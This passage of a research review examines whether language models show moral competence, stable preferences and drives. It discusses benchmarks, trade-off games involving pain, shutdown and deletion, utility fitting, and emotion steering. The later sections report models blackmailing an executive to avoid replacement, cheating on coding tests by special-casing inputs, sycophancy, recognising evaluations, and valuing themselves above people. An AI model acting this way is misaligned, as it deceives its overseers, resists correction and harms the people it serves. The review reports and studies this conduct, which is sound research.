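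The paraphrases produced much worse results. In the most extreme of 135 comparisons, changing the wording shifted a model's choices by 99 percentage points at the same level of stakes, and eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points. Libert and colleagues suggest that current agents may not be the kind of thing one can align. Three scripted scenarios are too few for such a broad conclusion, and the experiment did not include people, whose choices also vary with wording. The experiment does show that a tester who uses only one wording can badly misjudge what a model will do.

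Stability is not enough for competence either. Several models scored nearly full marks on the chemical leak scenario by deferring to the engineer no matter how much harm was at stake. This is consistent, but a model that ignored the harm would do the same. Libert and colleagues checked for rigidity by adding facts that made everyone involved favour one option. In the data-policy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had consistently chosen to answer the customer directly. It sometimes still did so after the legal team had warned it of errors in its internal documents and the customer had asked for the link. Across such cases, it picked the agreed option in only about 72% of runs. A model may also rank its values inconsistently, so *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether moral choices are transitive, though that question concerns preferences more generally.

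### The philosophers' rubrics in MoReBench

Swapping details tests whether a judgement depends on the right things, but it reveals less about the quality of the reasoning. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) set out to measure that quality with *MoReBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas. Each dilemma has a rubric, a list of points that a good analysis should cover. According to Zhu and Lazar, philosophers wrote the rubrics, with 10 to 30 criteria for each case, each weighted by importance. One criterion might be that the answer lists everyone the decision affects. The model writes an open-ended analysis, and another language model judges whether the analysis meets each criterion.

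This method doesn't require a single correct verdict, so two analyses can reach opposite conclusions and both score well if they address the considerations the philosophers thought important. On the 500 public dilemmas, leading models scored only about 60% to 75%, which suggested that they overlook many of these considerations.

Zhu and Lazar dispute this interpretation, though Lazar also co-authored Kilov's more sceptical study. They argue that the philosophers and the models had different tasks, since the philosophers listed everything that might matter while the models wrote an essay, and a good essay concentrates on a few considerations. For a fairer comparison, Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas and had the same automated judge check them for each of the philosophers' points.

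| Model | Score for the model's open answer | Philosophers' points in the model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The three frontier models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68% to 72% in their open answers. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models could identify many considerations that they left out of their essays. The essay also required them to choose what to include, which is an auxiliary demand.

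Zhu and Lazar also argue that the models' rubrics contained considerations the philosophers had missed. In a selected set of 100 cases, 11 models produced 5,748 points that were missing from the philosophers' rubrics, while the philosophers had 2,542 that were missing from the models'. They further argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too demanding. The instructions said that each criterion should cover one aspect and suit most good answers, but a single criterion might require an answer to mention a consideration and also explain how it affects the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria against these instructions. It rewrote 44% of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. After the revision, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

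### Does the reply succeed?

The lower half of the table is a problem for the reply. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.1 are small, older models, yet their rubrics captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. The frontier models beat the small ones by an average of 15 points on open answers, but by less than three points on rubrics. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models have extensive moral knowledge. It could also mean that the measure hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones. A long list that mentions honesty, consent, harm and the interests of everyone affected will match many of the points in almost any rubric.

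As a control to help decide between these explanations, the experimenter could compare the philosophers' rubric for one dilemma with a model's rubric for a different dilemma. If the mismatched rubric still captured 80% of the points, the high scores would reflect general moral vocabulary. If it captured 30%, even the small models would have to be identifying what matters in each dilemma.

The rewritten criteria have the same problem, because more general criteria are easier to satisfy and would raise scores whether or not the originals were unfair. After the change, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0%, above Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2%. Zhu and Lazar make a good case that some of the original criteria broke the benchmark's own rules. But a test can fail to measure moral reasoning if it is too strict about wording or too lenient about content.

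The content of the extra considerations also makes them less impressive. The largest group, 2,559 of the models' points, concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or suggesting steps to take. If we count only points about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, the models made 1,448 that the philosophers did not, compared with 1,330 made only by the philosophers. GPT-5.4, which had the best ratio of any model at more than four to one, also helped to decide which points were unique to each side, and may have favoured its own way of expressing things.

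A test that scores the considerations a model lists does not measure how the model weighs them. Suppose someone asks whether to report a colleague who steals medicine from a hospital for his sick child. Two models may both mention the theft, the child's illness, the loyalty owed to a colleague and the patients who might go without, yet one recommends reporting him and the other recommends silence. Their lists would get the same score, and that score would not show whether either recommendation would change if a patient had died for lack of the medicine.

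Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into finding the relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing those considerations, and making a recommendation that follows from this analysis. They think the rewritten benchmark supports the claim about weighing, but accept that a rubric cannot show whether a recommendation follows from the analysis. They also accept that a model may write a good rubric and still fail to find the relevant facts in a messy situation, so their findings are compatible with those of Kilov and colleagues.

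The reply's most persuasive point is that nobody gave MoReBench's open-ended task to people and scored their essays against the rubrics. If philosophers also scored 70%, the models' results would look much better. The reply therefore shows that the original scores are poor evidence of weak moral reasoning, but it does not provide comparably good evidence of strong moral reasoning.

### A procedure for judging a claim of moral competence

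Suppose a company claims that its model is morally competent to advise doctors on what to tell seriously ill patients. Someone judging the claim could proceed as follows:

1. **Find out what the company means.** If it means only that doctors approve of the advice, ratings by doctors are enough, and the claim concerns moral performance. If it means competence, the company should list in advance the facts on which the advice ought to depend, such as whether the patient has asked to know the diagnosis. Where moral traditions disagree, for example about telling the family first, it should name the standard it is using.
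2. **Look at the cases.** They should be new, and they should resemble the notes a doctor would actually have, with the patient's wishes somewhere among the test results and appointment times. If every case ends with a neatly stated dilemma, the model has not had to notice anything.
3. **Compare the effects of relevant and irrelevant changes.** The tester changes the patient's wishes in one version and only the wording or the day of the appointment in another, and runs each version many times. If the rate of advising full disclosure rises from 20% to 90% when the patient asks to know, but moves by only a few points when the wording changes, the advice probably depends on the patient's wishes. If both changes move it by 40 points, the claim fails.
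4. **Test the weighing.** The tester raises one consideration by degrees, such as the risk that the news will cause the patient serious harm, and checks whether the advice changes in a consistent direction and whether the model can say why it changed where it did.
5. **Include people and a weak model.** Both should do the same task, with the same scoring. If a small, old model scores as well as the company's, the score cannot support a claim of special competence. If experienced doctors also fail, the test may be demanding something other than moral judgement.
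6. **Let the model act.** If it can draft the letter to the patient, the letter should follow the advice that the model gave and the reasons it offered.
7. **Limit the conclusion to the kind of case tested.** On Libert and colleagues' combined score for coherence, which runs from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the data policy. A model that passes every step on disclosing diagnoses would still need separate testing before a hospital let it help decide who receives a transplant.

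## Testing whether choices reveal stable preferences

People do not always choose what they say they prefer. Someone who says she prefers fruit to chocolate may buy chocolate every day. Economists therefore distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report when asked, from *revealed preferences*, which observers infer from their choices. Researchers can study only revealed preferences in animals. A language model can also state its preferences, but its statements about itself are unreliable evidence, so researchers look at its choices as well.

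Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they chose in a described situation. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) argues that the experiment compared two kinds of stated preference, because the situation was hypothetical and the models had no reason to think they were facing a real choice.

### Five checks

A single choice reveals little, because a preference has to hold across wordings and occasions. Suppose a model chooses to write a poem instead of proofreading a letter. To find out whether it prefers writing poems, an experimenter can:

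- repeat the question, since a model that picks the poem in 26 of 50 runs is close to indifferent
- reword it, for instance by asking which task the model would rather skip
- reverse the order of the options, since a model that always picks the first one will seem to prefer the poem and then the letter
- vary the stakes, for instance by making the letter longer, and see whether the choices shift in a consistent direction
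- compare words with actions, by giving the model both tasks and letting it do only one

Rewording can include asking a different kind of question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models that read a description of a person's tastes and judge what that person would want. Suppose a model's answers imply that a lamp is worth $60 to someone and a vase $40. The model should then predict that she would rather buy the vase for $20 than the lamp for $50, because the vase leaves her $20 better off and the lamp only $10. According to the paper's title, models' answers to the two kinds of question are not consistent in this way.

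Varying the stakes is harder when an option has no natural quantity. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) solves this by arranging seven versions of an outcome in a ladder. Three versions weaken the feature that makes the outcome worth choosing and three strengthen it, so a model with coherent preferences should favour the higher of any two steps. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.5, check that each step was an improvement, because a badly built ladder could make a coherent model look incoherent.

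### Hermit crabs and electric shocks

A *motivational trade-off* is giving up some of one good to gain or avoid something else, in proportion to the amounts at stake. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel looked for one in hermit crabs, which live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one unless another is available. They adapted the shells to give the crab inside an electric shock every two seconds, each stronger than the last. Some crabs had a kind of shell the species prefers, and others had a less preferred kind. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reports that crabs left the preferred shells at 17.7 volts on average and the less preferred shells at 14.99 volts.

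*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* notes that the kind of shell made no difference to the voltage at which crabs first flinched, which suggests that the preferred shell did not simply shield them from the current. The crabs seem to have felt the shocks equally in each kind of shell, and the shell affected only when they left it. The researchers therefore do not regard leaving as a reflex, because a reflex, like the flinch, should occur at the same voltage regardless of the shell's value to the crab.

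Another experiment varied the apparent danger outside the shell. When the water smelled of a predator, 41% of the crabs left their shells during the shocks, compared with 80% when it smelled of a harmless animal and 95% when the researchers added no smell. The crabs that left did so at about the same voltage in all three groups.

Two competing reflexes could still explain these results, one to cling to the shell and one to escape, with a good shell or a dangerous smell strengthening the first. The crabs' later behaviour is harder to explain this way. Crabs that stayed in their shells through weaker shocks were quicker to approach a new shell and more likely to move into it, and another study found similar changes a day later. Elwood concludes that the results are consistent with pain but do not prove it. They are better evidence of a preference than of pain, since the crabs gave up something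 they needed and were less ready to give up a more valuable shell.

### Points against pain in language models

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted this method for language models. They told each model that it was playing a game in which it had to pick 1, 2 or 3 and would receive that many points, and that its goal was to get the most points. Picking 3, they said, would also cause a momentary feeling of pain. The stated pain ranged from 1 to 10 on a numerical scale, or from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" on a scale of eight descriptions. In a second experiment, instead of attaching pain to 3, they told the models that picking 2 would bring a feeling of pleasure.

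The researchers ran each version 50 times on each of nine models. When they mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, every model picked 3 in all 50 runs, so all of them could follow the basic rules. The researchers could also check whether a model understood the game by seeing if it picked 1, which never made sense because 2 brought more points and no pain. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, often picked 1 when the game involved pain or pleasure.

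To find where a model changed its mind, Keeling and colleagues fitted a curve to its choices:

P(points) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × intensity))

Here P(points) is the probability of picking 3. The intercept, *a*, reflects how strongly the model favours the points at zero intensity, and the slope, *b*, reflects how quickly this changes as intensity rises. The probability is one half when *a* + *b* × intensity equals zero, so the *switch point* is −*a*/*b*.

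Suppose the intercept is 9 and the slope is −1.5. The switch point is then 9/1.5, or 6. At intensity 4, the sum is 9 − 6 = 3, and the model picks the points about 95% of the time. At intensity 8, the sum is 9 − 12 = −3, and it picks them about 5% of the time. A slope closer to zero would make the change more gradual, and with a slope of zero, intensity would have no effect.

Cohere's Command R+ had almost this slope for pain on the numerical scale, at −1.46. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a steeper slope, at −2.79. It took the points in every run at levels 1 and 2, in 30% of runs at level 3 and in none at level 4. A model can have a significant slope without switching. Llama 3.1 405B took the points less often as the pain increased, but still did so in 68% of runs at level 10.

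| Model | Pain, numbers | Pain, words | Pleasure, numbers | Pleasure, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Switched | Switched, then reversed at "excruciating" | Switched | Switched |
| GPT-4o | Switched | Mostly avoided pain at every level | Switched | Switched, then split at "exhilarating" |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Switched | Switched | Always took points | Always took points |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly avoided pain at every level | Always avoided pain | Mostly took pleasure at every level | Switched |
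| Llama 3.1 405B | Took points less often as pain rose | Always took points | Took points less often as pleasure rose | Nearly always took points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Always avoided pain | Always avoided pain | Always took points | Always took points |
| PaLM 2 | Always avoided pain | Nearly always avoided pain | Always took points | Nearly always took points |
| Claude 3 Opus | Always avoided pain | Avoided pain or refused to play | Mostly took points | Took points, but often refused at high levels |
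| Llama 3.1 8B | Mostly avoided pain, no switch | Mostly avoided pain, no switch | Erratic | Erratic |

Four of the nine models switched in at least one condition, but only Command R+ switched in all four conditions. Even Command R+ behaved inconsistently at the top of the verbal pain scale, giving up the points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but accepting "excruciating" pain to get them. Keeling and colleagues suspect that it did not interpret "excruciating" as the worst level, which would make the word an auxiliary demand. Command R+ behaved consistently on the numerical scale, which supports this explanation.

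Safety training may explain why some models never switched. Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to play, saying it would not encourage self-harm. A model trained to avoid anything harmful might reject even the mildest pain, while one trained to be helpful might pursue the points because the user asked for them. Such training could hide a graded response to pain, as the researchers point out, but these models may equally have no such response.

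Keeling and colleagues also argue that a model's inconsistency across the four conditions does not show that it lacks a detailed representation of pain, because models may handle a problem well in one form and badly in another. This is a reasonable defence of a claim about representation, but it does not support a claim about preference, because a disposition that disappears when numbers are replaced with words is not a preference in the sense used here.

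### Copying people's descriptions of pain

The game is hard to interpret mainly because people have written a great deal about pain. They describe putting up with a slight ache to win a race and giving up when the pain becomes unbearable, and doctors ask patients to rate pain from 0 to 10. A model trained on such writing could reproduce these trade-offs whether or not it had any aversion of its own. Animals that trade off food against heat can't be imitating written descriptions.

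Keeling and colleagues think the results are evidence that some models represent how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people, but they leave open whether these representations motivate the models themselves. The pain is only described in the prompt and nothing in the model depends on it, so it is doubtful that any drive is involved.

The researchers also do not treat the game as a test of sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A trade-off in a rat supports a case for sentience partly because rats share relevant brain structures with people. The same inference is weaker for bees and weaker still for a language model. Some scientists also take trade-offs in animals as a sign that the brain combines information from different senses, but the models received everything as text. The researchers conclude that these models are not yet serious candidates for sentience,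 though the question deserves further investigation.

A useful control would be to describe the same game with a person as the player and ask the model what that person would choose. If the switch points were the same, the simplest explanation would be that the model was predicting human behaviour in both cases. If they differed, the experimenter would at least know that the model was not simply answering as it would for a person.

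### Shutdown, deletion and free time

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) kept the game but replaced pain and pleasure with events that could affect an AI system. In five versions, picking 3 led to reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, a period of shutdown or a chance of deletion. In the sixth, picking 2 brought free time. The researchers ran every level from 0 to 10 on eight models, 50 times each. At level 0 the event would not happen, so a model that still avoided 3 was reacting to the words alone.

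Eight models and six events make 48 combinations. In 23 of them, the intensity had a statistically significant effect on the choices. The researchers then sorted the combinations by the size and shape of the change:

| Pattern | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Large, gradual change | 1 |
| Clear switch at a threshold | 4 |
| Weak trade-off | 17 |
| No trade-off | 26 |

According to the abstract, 5 of the 48 combinations (10.4%) showed meaningful coherence, which matches the top two rows. The introduction gives 8.3%, which would be four combinations.

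Both figures probably understate how systematically the models responded. To reach the top two rows, a model's choices had to move in the same direction at every step. A model that took the points in 20 runs at one level and 21 at the next would fail, although a difference of one run in 50 could easily be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the points to never taking them as the restriction on its capabilities grew, but this counted as a weak trade-off because the change was not steady enough.

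The classification is also too broad in places. Claude Opus 4.1 had a switch point of 0.50 for deletion, halfway between no chance of deletion and the smallest chance. It took the points only when deletion was impossible, which is an absolute rule rather than a trade-off. Sonnet 4.5 is a better example of a trade-off because it accepted a chance of deletion up to level 4 and refused from level 5, which Mikaelson and colleagues interpret as a 50% risk.

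The only combination with a large, gradual change was Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities. But that prompt described the ends of the scale as no shutdown and the longest shutdown imaginable, so it is unclear which threat Gemini was responding to. Its switch point was 5.15 with this prompt and 0.49 with the prompt that was only about shutdown.

A model might also avoid shutdown only because shutdown would stop it from earning more points. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the models that the current round was the last. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, which counts against the explanation. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers take as partial support for the explanation. But the slope changed only from −0.20 to −0.16, and they ran the final-round version only 10 times per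 level instead of 50, so the result may have lost significance because of the smaller sample.

Copying is only slightly less likely with these threats than with talk of pain, since science fiction is full of machines that resist being switched off. The researchers also could not carry out most of what they described. The models gained no free time and lost no computing power, so the experiment tested stated preferences, whereas the hermit crabs really lost their shells.

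### Transitivity and the claim of coherent utilities

Another way to test for stable preferences is to check whether a subject's choices are consistent with each other. Preferences are *transitive* if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If she prefers C to A instead, her preferences form a cycle, and no ranking of the three can describe them. She could also keep losing money by paying a little to exchange C for B, then B for A, then A for C again. If preferences are transitive and cover every pair, one can assign each option a number, called its *utility*, so that the preferred option always has the higher number.

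Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim that language models have stable preferences. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then looked for cycles among sets of three outcomes, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of these sets, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%.

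Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to the choices. Because a model does not always give the same answer, they gave each outcome an average utility and a variance. The probability of choosing one outcome over another depends on the gap between their averages, divided by the square root of the sum of their variances. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, this ratio is 1, and the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time. The fitted utilities described larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. The researchers conclude that models have developed their own value systems, and that in some disturbing cases a model values itself above people.

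Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, in four areas, including religion and public policy. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

### Rankings that change with the order of the options

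*Do large language models rank moral values?* found much less order in moral choices. Katelyn Wasson, Kiwon Song and colleagues showed five models two short descriptions of wrongdoing at a time and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models.

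The researchers read the probabilities that each model assigned to "1" and "2" as the first token of its reply, rather than collecting written answers. A set of choices fitted a weak ordering if, for some ranking of the seven principles, the model always gave the option favoured by that ranking a probability of at least 50%. It fitted a decisive ordering if that probability was always at least 90%. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a weak ordering and only 8 a decisive one. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a weak ordering and 6 a decisive one.

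The models' choices clearly had some structure, because 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. There are about 2.1 million ways to decide 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking, so random choices would pass about once in 400 attempts.

However, the structure often depended on which description came first. Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each model at each level of severity, and in 26 of the 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or how the choices failed to form one. In one of Grok's sets, violating physical care went from the worst offence to the second least bad. A ranking that changes when two descriptions swap places is not a stable preference about the principles, though people's moral judgements also shift with the order of the options, and the experiment did not include people for comparison.

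Researchers often average answers across orders and items, which can make this instability disappear. In this invented example, a model judges three offences in two sets of questions, and each percentage is how often it considers the first offence worse:

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% | Cycle |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% | Cycle |
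| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | A, then B, then C |

Averaging the two sets of choices gives a consistent ranking, even though neither set fits one. Wasson and colleagues found much the same when they averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models then had a consistent ranking, with violations of physical care worst and disloyalty least bad, which is also how most people in an earlier study ranked them. The averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. The agreement with people is also hard to interpret, because the descriptions of physical harm were more severe than those of disloyalty at every level.

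A first-token probability may not be a good measure of what a model would choose after reasoning through the question, and the researchers had to switch reasoning off to obtain it. They also had to leave out Anthropic's models, for which these probabilities are not available. Repeating the test with written answers from reasoning models would show whether reasoning makes the rankings more stable.

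### Do the two findings conflict?

Mazeika and colleagues also presented every pair in both orders, but they pooled the answers before looking for cycles. A model that always picks the first option therefore appears indifferent rather than inconsistent. Pooling is a sensible way to cancel out position bias, and it cannot explain the whole result, since the larger models were also more decisive after pooling. But because the answers were pooled, the low rate of cycles is weak evidence of how often reversing the options would change a model's answer. Reporting the results separately for each order would show how often this happens.

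The options also differed in how closely matched they were. A pet parrot and a large fall in global poverty are easy to rank, and a slight bias towards the first option will not change the answer. Wasson and colleagues compared offences of roughly equal severity, where a slight bias can decide the answer. A system that correctly ranks very different options may therefore still fail to rank similar ones.

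The pass marks also differed. A set failed the moral test if even one of its 35 groups of three principles formed a cycle. If each group had a 1% chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others, about 30% of the sets would fail. The groups are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that many sets can fail even when cycles are very rare.

Both findings may therefore be right. Large models rank very different outcomes consistently, but their rankings of similar moral offences are fragile. Consistency does not establish the stronger claim that models have value systems of their own. A model that had learnt from human writing that people prefer health to illness and illness to death would give transitive answers simply by repeating those preferences.

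The evidence for stable preferences would be more convincing if the fitted utilities also predicted what models do. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, asking models to answer "A" or "B" about outcomes that their answers could not bring about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and found a gap between utility and behaviour, although the rankings had predicted the models' stated choices well. *AI Revealed Preferences* instead examines choices between real-world tasks, and cites another 2026 study of revealed preferences that found only moderate coherence. The claim that some models value themselves above people also needs a behavioural test, in which a model can protect itself by leaving a person worse off and has reason to believe that the choice is real.

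## Simulated and embodied drives

The language models that gave up points to avoid pain or shutdown were responding to words in a prompt, and nothing happened to them whichever number they picked. A hungry animal, by contrast, will die if it ignores its hunger for long enough.

A *simulated drive* exists only as a description in text or a computed variable, and nothing the system needs depends on it. An *embodied drive* regulates a condition that the system depends on to keep working. Both can influence what a system does, so observing behaviour alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

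### Hunger as a control loop

An animal constantly uses energy, so its reserves fall unless it eats. Its brain receives signals about those reserves and responds to a shortfall with hunger, which fades once the animal has eaten enough to restore them. A heating system works similarly. The thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting (the *set point*) and runs the boiler until the two match.

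A loop like this explains why an animal eats, but not how it learns where food is or what to do to get it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* points out that it also doesn't explain why animals look for nutrients before they are short of them. Theories of reinforcement learning do explain how an animal learns which actions bring reward, but they usually assume that food is rewarding without explaining why.

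### Reward as a reduction in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, joined the two theories by defining reward in terms of the body's needs. They define drive as the distance between the body's present state and its set points:

D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of one need, such as energy, and s₁ is its set point. The next pair describes another need, such as water, and so on. The exponents *n* and *m* determine how quickly drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. The reward for an action is the drive before the action minus the drive after it.

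The simplest useful case has a single need, with *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, so that drive is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and a meal adds 10:

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40² = 1,600 | 30² = 900 | 700 |
| 90 | 10² = 100 | 0² = 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 0² = 0 | 10² = 100 | −100 |

The same meal is worth seven times as much to the hungrier animal, and it is a punishment to an animal that is already full. Squaring the distance also makes the animal cautious. At energy 60, a meal of 10 brings a reward of 700 and a meal of 20 brings 1,200. A certain meal of 10 is therefore better than an even chance of 20 or nothing, which is worth 600 on average.

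Real needs also compete, so a very thirsty animal may lose interest in food. This doesn't happen in the squared case, which adds the needs together. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require *n* > *m* > 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the meal at energy 60 is still worth 700 to an animal with no thirst. If the animal is also 40 units short of water, the meal lowers drive only from about 2,263 to 1,836, so it is worth 427.

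Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, provided that it gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. In the squared case, for example, an animal at energy 60 could eat its fill at once for a reward of 1,600, or it could first starve itself down to 20, losing 4,800, and then eat its fill for 6,400. Both routes total 1,600, so an animal that weighted all rewards equally would have no reason to avoid starving. If a reward one step later counts for only nine-tenths as much, starving first brings only 960, so eating at once is better.

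The theory can also explain why animals act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their temperature less each day. On the ninth day, the cue came without alcohol and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learnt to warm up in advance. A simulated agent learnt the same response, because warming up kept its temperature closer to the set point over the following hours.

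An animal cannot wait for a meal to digest before learning from it, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate the meal's benefit. This would explain why animals seek out saccharin, which is sweet but contains no energy. It also fits an experiment in which thirsty animals worked for water in the mouth but not for water delivered to the stomach. Most of this support comes from simulations that reproduce known results, which is weaker evidence than predicting new ones. Later researchers have still found the framework useful, and *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends it to cover how the brain adjusts learned values to the body's state.

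These equations contain no term for feeling and don't require a body. A programmer can replace the animal's energy with a number in a computer, and the agent will learn to look for whatever raises it.

### Four kinds of drive

When someone claims that an artificial system has a drive, it helps to ask three questions. What happens to the system if it ignores the drive? Does the drive persist when nobody mentions it? Does it change what the system attends to and does, across many activities? The answers depend on where the drive is:

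| Where the drive is | If the system ignores it | Does it persist unmentioned? | Does it reorganise attention and action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a prompt, such as "you are starving" | Nothing happens to the system | Only while the words remain in the text the model is reading | Only as far as the model responds to the words |
| In a character that a model plays | The character becomes inconsistent | Partly, because the model can pick it up from earlier text | It can change the character's choices |
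| In a variable that steers a trained agent | The agent's reward falls, or the program ends the run | Yes, because the program updates it at every step | Yes, if training has tied behaviour to it |
| In a need of a physical system | The system is damaged or stops working | Yes | Only if the system detects the need and responds |

A character's drive is the hardest of these to classify. A model that writes about a hungry castaway has to keep him hungry until he finds food, although the model needs no food itself. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that role-play is a good way to understand chatbots in general. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes the chatbot in this account as a simulator that maintains a range of possible characters. On this view, a chatbot that begs its user not to switch it off may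 be playing a character who wants to survive. This explains the begging without assuming that the model itself wants to survive, but the behaviour can still be harmful, because a model that plays a frightened character may do what a frightened person would do.

A variable that steers an agent is more persistent. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses Keramati and Gutkin's approach to model feeding over long periods. In such a program, the agent's energy keeps falling whether or not anything refers to it, and the agent has to interrupt other activities to eat. Yet if the agent's energy reaches zero, the computer keeps running and the researcher can start again. The drive is therefore simulated by the definition above, even though it may control everything the agent does.

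A system can depend on a resource without having a drive to secure it. A language model in a data centre stops working if the power fails, but ordinarily nothing in the model tracks the power supply or acts to protect it. A robot that measures its battery, drops other tasks when the charge is low and returns to its charger has both the need and the drive.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, tells a real need from a described one by whether it remains when the text describing it is ignored or contradicted. A model can ignore a sentence about a low battery, or a later sentence can contradict it, but neither will recharge an empty battery. The test does not depend on whether the system uses words. Suppose a robot's software writes "battery at 12%" into the prompt of a language model that plans its route. If someone deletes the sentence, the battery will still run down. The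 text is part of a loop that regulates something real, and Zare accepts that such a loop could qualify.

### What changed when researchers altered emotion representations

Drives and emotions differ, but both can push behaviour in a particular direction. Much of the best evidence about such states in language models concerns emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, in which a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. They obtained a characteristic pattern of activity for each emotion by averaging the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average over all the emotions.

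These patterns respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The pattern for "terrified" was stronger when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although both messages sounded equally cheerful.

The researchers then strengthened or weakened the patterns while the model worked, which is called *steering*. They first asked it to choose between pairs of 64 activities and rated each activity by how often the model chose it, much as chess players are rated from their games. Strengthening "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. These were stated preferences, since the model never did the activities.

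Two other experiments gave the model a role or a task. In one, it played an AI assistant at a company and read emails revealing that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers counted how often it blackmailed him. In the other, it had to write a program that added up a list of numbers faster than was possible without cheating. It could cheat by having the program check whether the first few numbers rose in equal steps and, if so, use a formula for the sum. Such a program passed the tests but could give wrong answers on other lists.

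| Change to the model's activity | Blackmail | Cheating on the addition task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven programming tasks of this kind, cheating rose from about 5% when the "desperate" pattern was strongly suppressed to about 70% when it was strongly increased. This is good causal evidence that these patterns affect behaviour. Opposite changes had opposite effects, and strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. A general tendency to misbehave more after any disturbance to the model's activity would not explain these results.

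The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version identified the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. They are therefore poor estimates of how often the released model would blackmail someone. Steering also shows a pattern's effects when researchers change its strength, and these may differ from its effects at its usual strength.

The model's words did not reliably reveal these changes. With more "desperate" activity, it cheated without any obvious sign of emotion in its reasoning, but with less "calm" activity, it wrote in capitals and interrupted itself. Strengthening the "happy", "loving" or "calm" pattern made the model more sycophantic (readier to agree with users who were wrong). With a stronger "loving" pattern, it encouraged a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. Weakening these patterns made its answers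 harsher.

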